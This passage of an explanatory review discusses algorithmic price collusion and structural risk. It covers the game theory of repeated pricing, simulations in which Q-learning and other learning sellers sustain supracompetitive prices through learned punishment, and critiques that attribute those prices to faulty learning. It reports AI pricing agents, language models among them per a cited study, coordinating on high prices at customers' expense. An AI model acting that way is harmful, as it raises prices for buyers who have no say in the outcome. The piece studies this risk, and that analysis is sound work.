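# Algorithmic price collusion and flash crashes as evidence of structural risk from interacting automated agents

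## Equilibrium, tacit collusion and structural risk

Algorithmic price collusion occurs when competing sellers let software set their prices and the programs settle on high prices without being told to collude. A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in market prices that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. Automated traders following their own instructions have taken part in several, most famously in the United States on 6 May 2010. Writers on AI risk cite both as observed examples of structural risk, meaning harm that comes from the way agents interact and the incentives they face rather than from a malicious person or a faulty system.

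That reading may be wrong if the program charged a high price because it learned badly, if human managers would have charged the same price, or if someone wanted the result. Telling these possibilities apart takes a few terms from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which no participant can do better by changing only its own. The result need not be good for the participants. When the front rows at a stadium stand up, everyone behind has to stand too in order to see. Nobody sees better than before, but anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. Economists call this a Pareto-inferior equilibrium because another outcome, which no participant can reach alone, would be better for some and worse for none.

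In a repeated game, the same participants play the same round many times, and each can base its next move on what the others did before. A price that would make no sense in a single round can therefore be reasonable as part of a longer plan.

### A market with two sellers

Most of the pricing experiments use the same small market. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used it to test trial-and-error pricing programs, and *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) later used it to test language models. Two sellers each offer one product. Both products have quality a = 2 and cost c = 1 per unit to make, and buying nothing has value a₀ = 0. The parameter μ = 0.25 measures how different the two products seem to customers. If μ were close to zero, the slightest price difference would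 move every customer to the cheaper seller.

When the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of all potential customers is

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

and its profit is (p₁ − c) × q₁. Economists call this logit demand. A price cut wins customers gradually, some from the rival and some from among those who would otherwise have bought nothing.

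Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives two benchmark prices for the experiments. A seller that raises its price slightly earns more on each sale but loses some sales. Its best price is the one at which these two effects cancel, p₁ = c + μ/(1 − q₁). If both sellers meet this condition, each charges about 1.47. This is the competitive price, or static Nash price, which is the equilibrium when sellers compete only once. It is well above cost because the products differ a little and each seller has some customers who prefer its product.

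A single owner of both products loses nothing when a customer switches between them, only when a customer stops buying altogether. The condition therefore becomes p = c + μ/(1 − 2q), which gives a monopoly price of about 1.93. Any price above 1.47 is supracompetitive, whatever the reason for it.

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Potential customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
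| Both charge 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 6% |
| Both charge 1.93 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 27% |
| First charges 1.66, second 1.93 | 0.412 | 0.201 | 16% |

The last row shows why the monopoly price is fragile. By Garra's condition, the best price against a rival that charges 1.93 is 1.66. A seller that cuts its price to 1.66 raises its profit from 0.337 to about 0.41 and reduces the rival's profit to about 0.20, less than the rival would earn under ordinary competition. If the market opened only once, both sellers would anticipate this and end up charging 1.47.

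### What the future is worth

In a repeated game, the answer depends on how much a seller cares about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A seller with δ = 0 cares only about the current round, while a seller with δ close to 1 values profit in the next round almost as much as profit in this one.

Suppose both sellers follow a simple rule. Each charges 1.93 as long as both have always done so, and once anyone has charged less, each charges 1.47 for ever. A seller that keeps to the rule earns 0.337 in every round, worth 0.337/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that undercuts earns 0.412 once and 0.223 in every later round, worth 0.412 + 0.223 × δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the rule pays when

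δ ≥ (0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.4,

the same threshold that Calvano and colleagues give for their market. At δ = 0.2, undercutting is worth 0.47 and patience 0.42, so the high price collapses. At δ = 0.95, the value in their main simulations, patience is worth 6.75 and undercutting 4.65. The threat is also credible. Once both sellers have fallen back to 1.47, neither can gain by leaving that price alone, so carrying out the punishment is itself an equilibrium.

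More sellers make the high price harder to sustain. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) analyzes the same market with four sellers, where the competitive price falls to 1.33 and the monopoly price rises to 2.05. A seller that undercuts the others by charging 1.50 raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and cuts each rival's to 0.08. Repeating the calculation above with four sellers and the most profitable undercut gives a threshold of about 0.56.

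Software can easily meet both thresholds. A program that resets prices every hour loses almost nothing by waiting one round, so its discount factor is very close to 1. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that a price above the one-round equilibrium can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, depending on the strategies in use. Charging 1.47 for ever is also an equilibrium, and so are many prices in between. The experiments are useful because theory identifies the prices two patient sellers could keep up, but not which of those prices two programs will find.

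Whether pricing programs collude also depends on how they learn. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) study learners that come to avoid any price that has almost always earned less than some particular alternative. They prove that two such learners in a symmetric logit market end up close to the competitive price nearly all the time. Holding the monopoly price requires accepting a loss now for a gain later, which these learners cannot do. Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation, can accept such a loss.

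### Measuring how far prices have risen

The experiments usually report one number, the profit gain Δ. It is the share of the distance from competitive profit to monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

Δ = (average profit per seller − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223)

The profit gain Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. Because profit flattens out near the monopoly price, Δ can be high even when prices are well below that level. If both sellers charge 1.70, halfway between the two benchmark prices, each earns about 0.304 and Δ is 0.71. Garra applies the same fraction to prices, which gives 0.5 at 1.70. A profit gain of 70 percent therefore corresponds to a lower price than a price index of 70 percent.

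Very high prices also distort Δ. Customers leave and profits fall until, at a price of about 2.35, each seller again earns 0.223. Δ is then zero even though the price is far above the monopoly level, and at higher prices Δ is negative. Lee therefore reports a price index alongside Δ.

### Why a high price is not proof of collusion

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) defines tacit collusion as the ability of a few sellers to coordinate on higher prices or profits without an explicit agreement, at their customers' expense. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) defines this coordination more strictly. Firms collude when their strategies contain a reward-punishment scheme, in which a firm can expect favourable treatment from its rivals later if it keeps to the high price and retaliation if it departs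 from it. The rule in the worked example is the simplest scheme of this kind. A short price war followed by a return to high prices would also qualify.

On this definition, the high price is a result of collusion, but it can have other causes. Harrington gives the example of a government that sets a minimum price above the competitive level. Every seller then charges a supracompetitive price without colluding.

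A more awkward possibility for the experiments is that the programs learned badly. In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak simulated learning programs that chose how much to produce, and found that they held output down, which raises prices. Calvano and colleagues question whether this was collusion, because output fell even further when the programs had no memory and no interest in the future. A program without memory cannot punish a rival, so something else must have kept output low. The most likely explanation is that the programs had not learned to compete.

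If high prices result from mistakes, a competent rival can undercut them, keep the gain and force the other sellers to adapt or leave. But if sellers keep prices high by punishing price cuts, they will retaliate, and the rival will conclude that the high price was worth keeping. To tell which is happening, an observer has to know how the sellers would respond to a price cut, even if nobody makes one. That is hard to learn about human managers. Harrington observes in *Collusion and Autonomous Pricing Agents* that it is easier with software, because the pricing strategy is written in the algorithm. In a simulation, researchers can force one program to cut its price and watch how the other responds.

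Fish and colleagues deliberately define algorithmic collusion more broadly than the strict definition does, as any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without humans designing them to. They look for punishment separately. A headline that AI agents "colluded" may therefore refer to a reward-punishment scheme or only to a high price.

### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the term structural risk to the discussion of AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically or maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. A technology can also do damage by changing the situation in which people make decisions, even when it works as intended and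 nobody misuses it. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one contested reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to cause a war that few had sought.

They separate the categories by asking what would have had to be different to prevent the harm. In cases of misuse or accident, one agent, a wrongdoer or a careless engineer, could have made the harm much less likely by acting better. The structural view starts from cases in which changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use this idea to define structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety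 controls, would not have prevented. They add that the categories overlap and that many real scenarios will mix them.

Price collusion fits this picture less well than its use as an example suggests, because the harm falls on people other than the players. The spectators who stand at the stadium are the ones who suffer, whereas both sellers in the logit market prefer a price of 1.93 to one of 1.47. If only the sellers count, competition is the Pareto-inferior equilibrium, in which firms "leave money on the table", as Harrington puts it, and collusion is the way out. The loss falls on customers, who appear in the model only as a demand formula and choose no strategy.

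Buyers' loss is large, as measured in the usual way by consumer surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay. In a logit market, consumer surplus changes by μ times the change in the natural logarithm of the demand formula's denominator. When both prices rise from 1.47 to 1.93, it falls by about 0.39 per potential customer, while the two sellers together gain about 0.23. If customers count as participants, neither price is Pareto-inferior to the other, because a move in either direction hurts somebody.

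Collusion might therefore show that agents pursuing their own aims can arrive, without anyone planning it, at an outcome that harms people outside the game. It cannot show that sensible agents will trap themselves in an outcome they would all reject. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concept of structural risk covers both kinds of outcome, because it concerns the source of the harm and does not require the decision-makers to be among the victims. The two still call for different remedies, because people caught in a Pareto-inferior equilibrium have a reason to welcome a rule that frees them, while colluding sellers have a reason to oppose a rule that would stop them from colluding.

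### Five tests for the cases

Five questions separate the cases that support the structural reading from those that only resemble it.

1. Did anyone intend the outcome? If so, the case looks more like misuse. Harrington imagines two managers at competing firms, each of whom buys learning software without knowing that the other has done the same. Both want higher profits, neither plans to collude, and prices rise anyway. He argues that current American cartel law would not reach them, because it requires an agreement. Real cases can be murkier, since a firm may choose a program precisely because it has a name for keeping prices up.

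2. Was each participant close to its best response? If a program was leaving easy profit behind, the high price may be a fault that better engineering would remove. Calvano and colleagues check this by holding the rival's learned strategy fixed, calculating the best possible reply to it, and recording how much the program falls short. The answer depends on how far ahead the calculation looks. A seller at 1.93 forgoes about 0.07 of profit this round by not undercutting, and forgoes nothing if its rival would punish the cut.

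3. Did automation change the outcome from what people would have produced? Δ cannot settle this, because its zero point is a theoretical price and human sellers do not always charge it. People colluded long before computers: Harrington mentions a pact between Pope Paul II and King Ferdinand of Naples to restrict competition in the sale of alum, more than four centuries before the first American cartel law. A fair comparison needs people in the same market, or the same market before the software arrived.

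4. Who was worse off? Losses may fall on the participants themselves, on their customers or on bystanders. Only losses that all the participants share, and that some other outcome would have spared them, make the case an example of agents trapping themselves.

5. Could one participant have prevented it alone? This is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own criterion, and the two-seller market comes out badly on it. If one seller charges 1.47 whatever happens, the other's best reply is 1.47 as well, and the high price is gone. Taken literally, the definition that Shah and colleagues use would exclude such a market. But the seller that ends the collusion gives up a third of its profit, so it has the power to stop the harm and no reason of its own to use it. In a market with thousands of traders, even the power may be missing.

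## Q-learning sellers in a simulated duopoly

Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning programs into the logit market and let them set prices against each other repeatedly until neither changed its strategy. The programs had no instructions to collude, could not exchange messages, and began with no knowledge of demand or of each other. Earlier simulations, such as Waltman and Kaymak's, had produced high prices in this way. The 2020 experiment went further by examining the learned strategies to find out whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or had merely failed to learn to compete.

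### How the programs learn

A Q-learning program keeps a table, called the Q-table, with a row for each state (a situation the program can recognise) and a column for each action. Each cell holds a running estimate of the immediate profit from taking that action in that state, plus the discounted profit of every later period, assuming the program always picks the action with the highest estimate from then on.

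Calvano and colleagues kept the table small by allowing only 15 prices and giving each program a memory of one period. The prices are evenly spaced from 1.43 to 1.97, just below the competitive price of 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of 1.93. The state is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period, so the table has 15 × 15 = 225 states and, with 15 possible prices in each, 3,375 cells.

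In every period the program observes the state s, charges a price a, earns a profit π and arrives in a new state s′. It then revises the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × (highest Q in s′)]

The term in square brackets is the new estimate, which is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the cell's value moves towards that estimate.

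Suppose, with invented table entries, that both sellers have been charging 1.78. In the program's table, the entry for charging 1.78 again is 6.46 and the entry for cutting to 1.62 is 6.40. The program tries the cut and earns 0.355 instead of the usual 0.323. The highest entry in the row for the new prices, 1.62 and 1.78, is 6.20, because the rival responded with a low price on earlier visits. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new estimate for the cut is 0.355 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.245, which lowers its entry from 6.40 to 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × 6.245 ≈ 6.38.

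If the rival had never retaliated, the highest entry in the new row would have been about 6.46 and the fresh estimate 6.49. Repeated visits would have raised the cell above 6.46, and the program would have begun to undercut. Retaliation appears in the table only as lower numbers in the rows that follow a price cut, and there is no entry for agreement or punishment.

A program that always chose the price it rated highest would never learn what the other prices were worth. So in period t each program picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt) and otherwise picks the price with the highest entry. A larger β makes the experimenting fade sooner. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, β is 4 × 10⁻⁶, and a program still chooses at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, 14 percent after 500,000 and less than 2 percent after a million.

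Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning finds the best strategy for a single learner in a stable environment. There is no such proof for two sellers who learn at the same time, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. Calvano and colleagues therefore had to check afterwards whether the programs' strategies had stopped changing and whether they were good.

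### High prices in nearly every session

They tested every combination of 100 values of α, from 0.025 to 0.25, and 100 values of β, up to 2 × 10⁻⁵, running 1,000 sessions for each of the 10,000 combinations. At the highest β, a program visits each cell only about four times through random experimentation, which is barely enough for decent learning. They counted a session as converged when both programs' preferred prices in all 225 states had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods.

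Nearly all sessions converged. Convergence took 850,000 periods on average at the midpoint of the grid, and from about 400,000 to several million across the grid. The average profit gain Δ was between 70 and 90 percent at every grid point, so the result does not depend on a particular choice of learning parameters. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely reached the monopoly level.

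In the featured setting, with α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the average Δ was 85 percent. Two sellers charging the same price would earn that much at a price of about 1.77. The programs reached high profits through different pricing patterns. In 28 percent of sessions, both settled on the same constant price, and in 37 percent they settled on different constant prices. In the remaining sessions, prices cycled, usually repeating every two periods.

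Calvano and colleagues then compared each program's final strategy with the best response to its rival's. In about half the sessions of the featured setting, both sellers were playing a best response at the prices they reached. Over all sessions, sellers fell short of the achievable payoff by an average of 0.2 percent. The researchers attribute many of the misses to the coarse price grid, since the ideal price may fall between two permitted ones.

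Sessions in which both sellers were at a best response had an average Δ of 85.4 percent, against 84.9 percent overall. If mistakes had caused the high prices, those sessions should have been more competitive. The sellers' strategies were less accurate in states they never reached. They very rarely had a best response for all 225 states, although their average shortfall there was still below 2 percent.

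### Forcing one seller to cut its price

Finding that a program plays a best response at the prevailing price does not explain what keeps the price up. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. They let the rival respond with its learned strategy and then returned control to the first program.

Suppose two sellers are both charging 1.78, the most common shared price, and one is forced to cut its price. Whatever the size of the cut, the rival lowers its price by about 13 percent in the next period, to roughly 1.54, and the seller that cut moves to about the same level. Both then raise their prices step by step, and in most cases they return to 1.78 after five to seven periods.

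Profits calculated from the logit formula show why the price cut is unprofitable. A seller that drops from 1.78 to 1.58 while its rival keeps its price unchanged earns about 0.355 instead of 0.323, a gain of 0.032. One period later, with the rival at 1.54 and its own price at about 1.55, it earns 0.249, a loss of 0.074 from the original profit. This is more than twice the gain, and prices have not yet recovered. Over the whole episode, the forced cut lowered the seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

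The response is most striking when the initial price cut is very small. When one seller is pushed from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers drop to about 1.55 in the next period. Calvano and colleagues argue that this is consistent with punishment, because a system sliding back to its resting point would not first move further away from it. Across the grid of learning parameters, harsher responses were also associated with higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

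No pair of programs learned the textbook strategy of punishing a price cut with a permanent price war. The researchers explain that one program will sooner or later cut its price by chance while experimenting, which would leave a pair using that strategy stuck at low prices. Programs that return to their earlier prices do better. In 92 percent of sessions, the pair returned to its long-run prices from all 225 possible starting points, including those where both sellers had departed from them.

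That last result could also mean that prices return after any disturbance, rather than because the sellers are enforcing a price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the forced cut on 1,024 pairs of sellers and found it unprofitable in 92 percent of them. But they also calculated that the best longer departure would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5 percent on average.

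### Taking away the means to punish

If punishment keeps prices high, prices should fall when punishment becomes impossible or stops mattering. This largely happened in the 2020 experiment, but not in Waltman and Kaymak's earlier one.

When the programs had no memory, Δ was only slightly higher than the coarse price grid would produce by itself. The grid does not contain the exact competitive price, so two sellers that settle on the nearest permitted price above it, 1.51, have a Δ of about 12 percent.

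Impatience had nearly the same effect. As the discount factor δ fell from 0.95 to 0.35, just below the 0.4 threshold under which the monopoly price is unsustainable in theory, Δ fell from 85 percent to 16 percent. When δ fell further, Δ rose slightly, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect a side effect of the update rule, because a lower δ also changes how much weight the programs give new experience relative to old. The increase suggests that every economic parameter in these experiments may also affect how well the programs learn.

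With three sellers Δ fell to 64 percent, and with four to 56 percent, as theory predicts. But a third seller enlarges the table from 3,375 cells to around 50,000, and a fourth to more than 750,000, and the programs were given no more time to experiment. When the researchers allowed three sellers to experiment more, Δ rose to nearly 75 percent. Part of the fall therefore came from poorer learning rather than from the greater difficulty of colluding with more sellers. Punishments in the larger markets were generally longer and harsher.

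Other changes to the market reduced profits without restoring competition:

| Change to the two-seller market | Average profit gain Δ |
|---|---|
| None (featured setting) | 85% |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 76% |
| Demand varies at random, smaller shocks | 80% |
| Demand varies at random, larger shocks | 70% |
| 100 permitted prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| The two products are perfect substitutes | more than 77% |
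| An additional seller enters and leaves at random | less than 60% |

The programs still coordinated when their costs differed, with the less efficient seller taking a disproportionate share of the gain. Economists usually expect unequal costs to hinder collusion, because the sellers have to settle how to divide the gains as well as how high to price. Random entry and exit disrupted collusion the most. In those sessions, both sellers were at a best response less than 10 percent of the time, punishments were mild, and a sizeable fraction of price cuts were profitable, so a Δ approaching 60 percent in that market is weaker evidence of collusion than the same figure in a market where sellers punish reliably.

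### Sellers that take turns

Competing programs are unlikely to change their prices at the same moment. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, therefore had two Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices, so that one price stays fixed while the other changes. The products are identical and cost nothing to make. The seller with the lower price serves the whole market, and the two split it if their prices are equal.

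Klein's main simulations allowed seven prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth. Each program's only input was its rival's current price, so its table had 49 cells. The monopoly price is 0.5, which gives each seller a profit of 0.125 per period. Klein's competitive benchmark was about 0.061, the average profit in a cycle where the sellers undercut each other one step at a time and then start again from the top. This benchmark is cautious because it is well above the near-zero profit of sellers that price at cost.

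After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 pairs had reached what Klein calls a collusive equilibrium, in which profits exceed the benchmark and neither seller could do better against the other's strategy. Of these, 241 pairs charged the monopoly price of 0.5. When one seller in those 241 markets was forced to cut its price, a series of further cuts followed that cost it more than it had gained. A few periods later the price jumped straight back to 0.5. A program here can punish a price cut without remembering past prices, because the rival's low price is still in force when the program next sets its own.

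With 25 permitted prices, however, almost no pair reached an equilibrium. Most fell into Edgeworth cycles, in which the price falls in small steps, jumps up and starts to fall again, a pattern economists have often observed at petrol stations. In each pair the same seller always made the costly jump while the other waited and profited from it. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark. The seller that waited was playing a best response, but the one that kept raising the price was not, so these high prices depend partly on a program that has learned badly.

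### Sellers that cannot see each other

Programs can punish a rival only if they can tell that it has stopped colluding, so a regulator might hope to prevent collusion by hiding sellers' choices from each other. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), by the same four economists who ran the 2020 experiment, tested Q-learning programs under that condition.

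Each seller in the simulated market chooses how much to produce. The price is a demand level minus the two sellers' total output, and the demand level is 290 or 310 with equal probability in each period. Competing sellers would produce 100 units each, while sellers in a perfect cartel would produce 75 each. Each seller's program observes the last market price but never its rival's output. If it produced 85 units and sees a price of 120, it cannot tell whether demand was low and the rival also produced 85, or demand was high and the rival produced 105.

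The sellers still captured 76 percent of the possible gain, compared with 84 percent when demand was constant and they could see each other's output. Other effects also influence this difference, because random demand lowers profits even when output is visible, and a program that tracks only the price has a smaller table, which makes learning easier. After separating these effects, Calzolari and colleagues attribute a loss of about 9 percentage points to the hidden information. With much larger demand shocks, the loss was about 17 points, and the sellers still captured 72 percent of the possible gain. With the original shocks, three sellers captured 73 percent and four captured 67 percent.

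The programs also had to end a price war without counting how long it had lasted, because they remembered only one period. The average learned strategy does this by basing each response on the last price. After a low price, both sellers produce more, but not enough to push the price lower still. The price therefore recovers slightly, the next response is milder, and after several rounds both sellers return to their restricted output.

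A random fall in demand sets off the same price war as a rival's overproduction. If sellers never responded to such falls, a rival could overproduce without being punished, so colluding sellers sometimes enter price wars even when no one has cheated. In this model, hiding output makes collusion less profitable but does not prevent it.

### How long the learning takes

Calvano and colleagues present the 2020 experiment as a proof of concept and name slow learning as its main limitation. They deliberately chose programs that learn slowly and let them interact for as long as the programs needed. The 850,000 periods at the grid's midpoint equal about eight years if sellers reprice every five minutes and 97 years if they reprice every hour, which is longer than any firm would wait for a pricing program to become profitable.

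The researchers offer two partial replies. Profits start to rise well before the strategies have settled, so customers could be paying more long before learning ends. Firms may also train their programs in a simulation before using them. To test how much of that training would carry over, the researchers matched each trained program with a new partner and switched off random experimenting. Δ fell at once from 85 percent to about 20 percent. Almost all of what the programs had learned was how to coordinate with one particular partner. The programs then adapted to their new partners in less than a tenth of the original learning time, although profits ended somewhat lower than before.

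Q-learning is slow because it updates one cell at a time and treats each price as unrelated to its neighbours. Updating the estimate for a price of 1.78 does not change the estimate for 1.82. Frick (2026) points to a second cause in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*. A rival cannot punish anyone while it is choosing prices at random, so a program can learn to collude only after most of the experimenting is over.

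Frick tested a newer learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, in the same logit market. It uses neural networks to estimate the value of prices as a smooth function, so each observation also updates the estimates for similar prices. Some pairs reached high prices backed by punishment within about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years of hourly repricing, but this faster learning was less reliable. The average Δ was about 30 percent, and a forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in only 36 percent of tests, although the profitable cuts usually gained very little.

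Another modern method in Frick's tests, proximal policy optimisation, was ten times faster still. It reached profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly repricing. But the programs trained this way charged high prices unconditionally and had not learned to punish undercutting, so a rival could have taken their customers by charging less.

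## Other explanations of the high prices, and how people play the same game

The forced price cuts suggest that many Q-learning sellers had learned to punish undercutting. Critics reply that the programs may have reached high prices because they learned badly, and that no sensible firm would use them.

### The case against Q-learning sellers

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) re-examined the 2020 experiment of Calvano and colleagues. Their simplest objection is that the programs needed at least 400,000 rounds to converge, while at δ = 0.95 everything a seller earns after the first 165 rounds adds less than 0.1 percent to its discounted profit. In those first 165 rounds the programs choose nearly every price at random, so their earnings depend on the list of permitted prices. Two sellers choosing at random from the 2020 list, which ran from 1.43 to 1.97, earn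 0.280 each, about a quarter more than the 0.223 that competing sellers earn. If the list instead starts just above cost and is centred on the competitive price, they earn only 0.172.

A more patient seller would care about later rounds, but patience also makes learning harder. In a version of the market with only two prices, 1.47 and 1.93, the share of pairs that learned a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero as δ approached 1.

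Each seller chooses between two prices, 1.47 and 1.93, and remembers only the previous round. This leaves only 16 possible strategies per seller, so den Boer and colleagues could calculate every equilibrium. In the first, both sellers always charge 1.47. In the second, "grim trigger", any price cut starts a permanent price war. In the third, "win-stay, lose-shift", a seller charges 1.93 if both charged the same price in the previous round and 1.47 otherwise, so a price cut leads to one round of low prices and then a recovery.

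Of 1,000 simulated pairs, 41 percent settled on win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4 percent on grim trigger and 3.6 percent on permanent low prices. The other 53 percent reached no equilibrium. Both sellers still charged 1.93 about three quarters of the time, which means many of the high prices came from pairs in which at least one seller could have earned more by changing strategy.

They also show that the response to a forced price cut can be misleading. Suppose sellers A and B both charge 1.93, except after a round in which A alone undercut, when both charge 1.47. If a researcher forces A to cut its price, both sellers charge 1.47 in the next round and then return to 1.93. The cut leaves A worse off at any δ above 0.27, which looks like punishment. But A never reacts when B undercuts, so B could charge 1.47 in every round while A stays at 1.93.

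A single forced price cut therefore cannot show that two sellers are in equilibrium. But Calvano and colleagues also tested whether each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's at the prices they reached, and in about half of their featured sessions both were. Passing up an immediate gain from undercutting can be a best response only if undercutting would lose the seller more profit later, so something in the rival's strategy must have deterred it. The objection is strongest for the remaining sessions.

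Den Boer and colleagues also ask why a firm would choose Q-learning. They matched it against Exp3, a standard learning algorithm that has no memory of the rival's prices and gradually favours the prices that have earned the most. The table gives a seller's discounted profit at δ = 0.9999, on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. The high list of permitted prices raises all four figures.

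| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Seller uses Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

Exp3 earns more than Q-learning whichever program the rival uses, so two firms choosing between them would both pick Exp3. Each would then earn 0.37, although each would have earned 0.49 if both had used Q-learning. The choice of software is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma for the sellers, and this time customers benefit.

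The 2026 *Management Science* version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the simulated competitors start at the same moment with the same program, settings and price lists. It concludes that such synchronisation "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement". *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that algorithmic collusion requires designers to coordinate their programs' parameters, and that this amounts to explicit collusion. If so, algorithmic collusion would be misuse rather than a structural risk.

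### What the defenders reply

Like Calvano and colleagues, Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, answers the objection about time by suggesting that firms train their programs in a simulated market first. Developers also trained Go and chess programs in simulation first.

Den Boer and colleagues anticipated this reply. They point out that the rules of Go are known in advance, whereas a firm can learn what its customers will pay only by selling to them. Werner thinks firms can estimate demand well enough from data to build a useful simulation. That is plausible for an established product, but the 2020 programs initially lost most of their coordination when paired with new partners.

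Werner's simulations of a simpler market give some support to the equilibrium reading. The programs learned strategies that made price cuts unprofitable in 81.4 percent of runs with two sellers and 62.7 percent with three. It is less clear whether firms use such programs. Werner cites Alibaba researchers who reported a pricing system based on a form of Q-learning, but *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is particularly widespread in pricing.

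Den Boer and colleagues do not rule out algorithmic collusion, but they ask for a demonstration in which demand is random and initially unknown, profits count from the first round, and sellers are not synchronized at the start. They also require the program to do well against competitive rivals, which a program that cooperates with its own copy may fail to do.

### How faulty learning can raise prices

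A program may learn to set high prices by mistake if it stops experimenting before it has tried undercutting often enough to discover that it is profitable. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated programs operating batteries and found that they quickly reached what looked like collusion. They attribute this to imperfect exploration and show that a regulator could restore good outcomes by intervening while the programs learn. In related simulations in *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones, so progress in software might sometimes lower prices.

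Too little experimenting cannot fully explain the high prices. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, the share of pairs that learned to punish price cuts rose from 16 to 55 percent when the programs experimented for a thousand times longer. A program also has to experiment to discover how its rival retaliates.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes a second mechanism, spontaneous coupling, which links the two programs' errors. For example, two programs might have no memory, ignore the future and choose between prices of 1.47 and 1.93. While both charge 1.47, each earns 0.223, and its estimate of the profit from that price falls towards 0.223. Its estimate for 1.93 hardly changes, because it rarely tries that price. Once the estimate for 1.47 drops below the estimate for 1.93, the program switches to 1.93.

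Both programs have been through the same rounds, so they tend to switch at about the same time, and each then earns 0.337. Eventually one of them tries 1.47 again, earns 0.368 by undercutting and keeps that price. The other program, left with 0.118, lowers its price too, and the cycle starts again. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), Banchio and Mantegazza proved that this alternation occurs at moderate rates of experimenting. Neither program is enforcing the high price, so preventing sellers from monitoring each other would do little to stop the cycle. But coupling is unlikely to explain most of the 2020 result, because profits there fell almost to the competitive level when the programs had no memory.

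The third mechanism depends on what a program learns from each sale. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared programs that learn only about the price they charged with programs that also calculate what other prices would have earned. Suppose both sellers charge 1.93. The first kind of program records a profit of 0.337 and learns nothing about other prices. The second also calculates that 1.66 would have earned 0.412, so it learns that undercutting is more profitable without trying it.

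The effect on prices was large. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, the same economists tested programs that ignored future profits, so the threat of retaliation could not have kept prices high. Programs that considered alternative prices came to charge competitive prices, while those that learned only from the price they charged could end up close to the monopoly price. The latter charged high prices because they lacked information that a firm with a reasonable model of demand could supply.

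### High prices without threats

In the cases described so far, high prices have come either from punishment or from poor learning. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove that high prices can also arise when neither seller threatens the other and both optimise. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) brought this line of research to a wider audience.

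The theory rests on the idea of regret. After T rounds, a seller compares its actual profit with what the best single price would have earned against the same prices from its rival:

regret = (1/T) × [profit from the best fixed price − actual profit]

A no-regret algorithm, such as Exp3, guarantees that this average shrinks towards zero, or below it, whatever the rival does. Such an algorithm seems to compete honestly, since it keeps searching for the most profitable price and never punishes its rival.

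Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study a market in which one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and a second seller then enters. They prove that the entrant can earn a constant fraction of monopoly revenue with a non-responsive strategy, one that ignores everything the first seller does.

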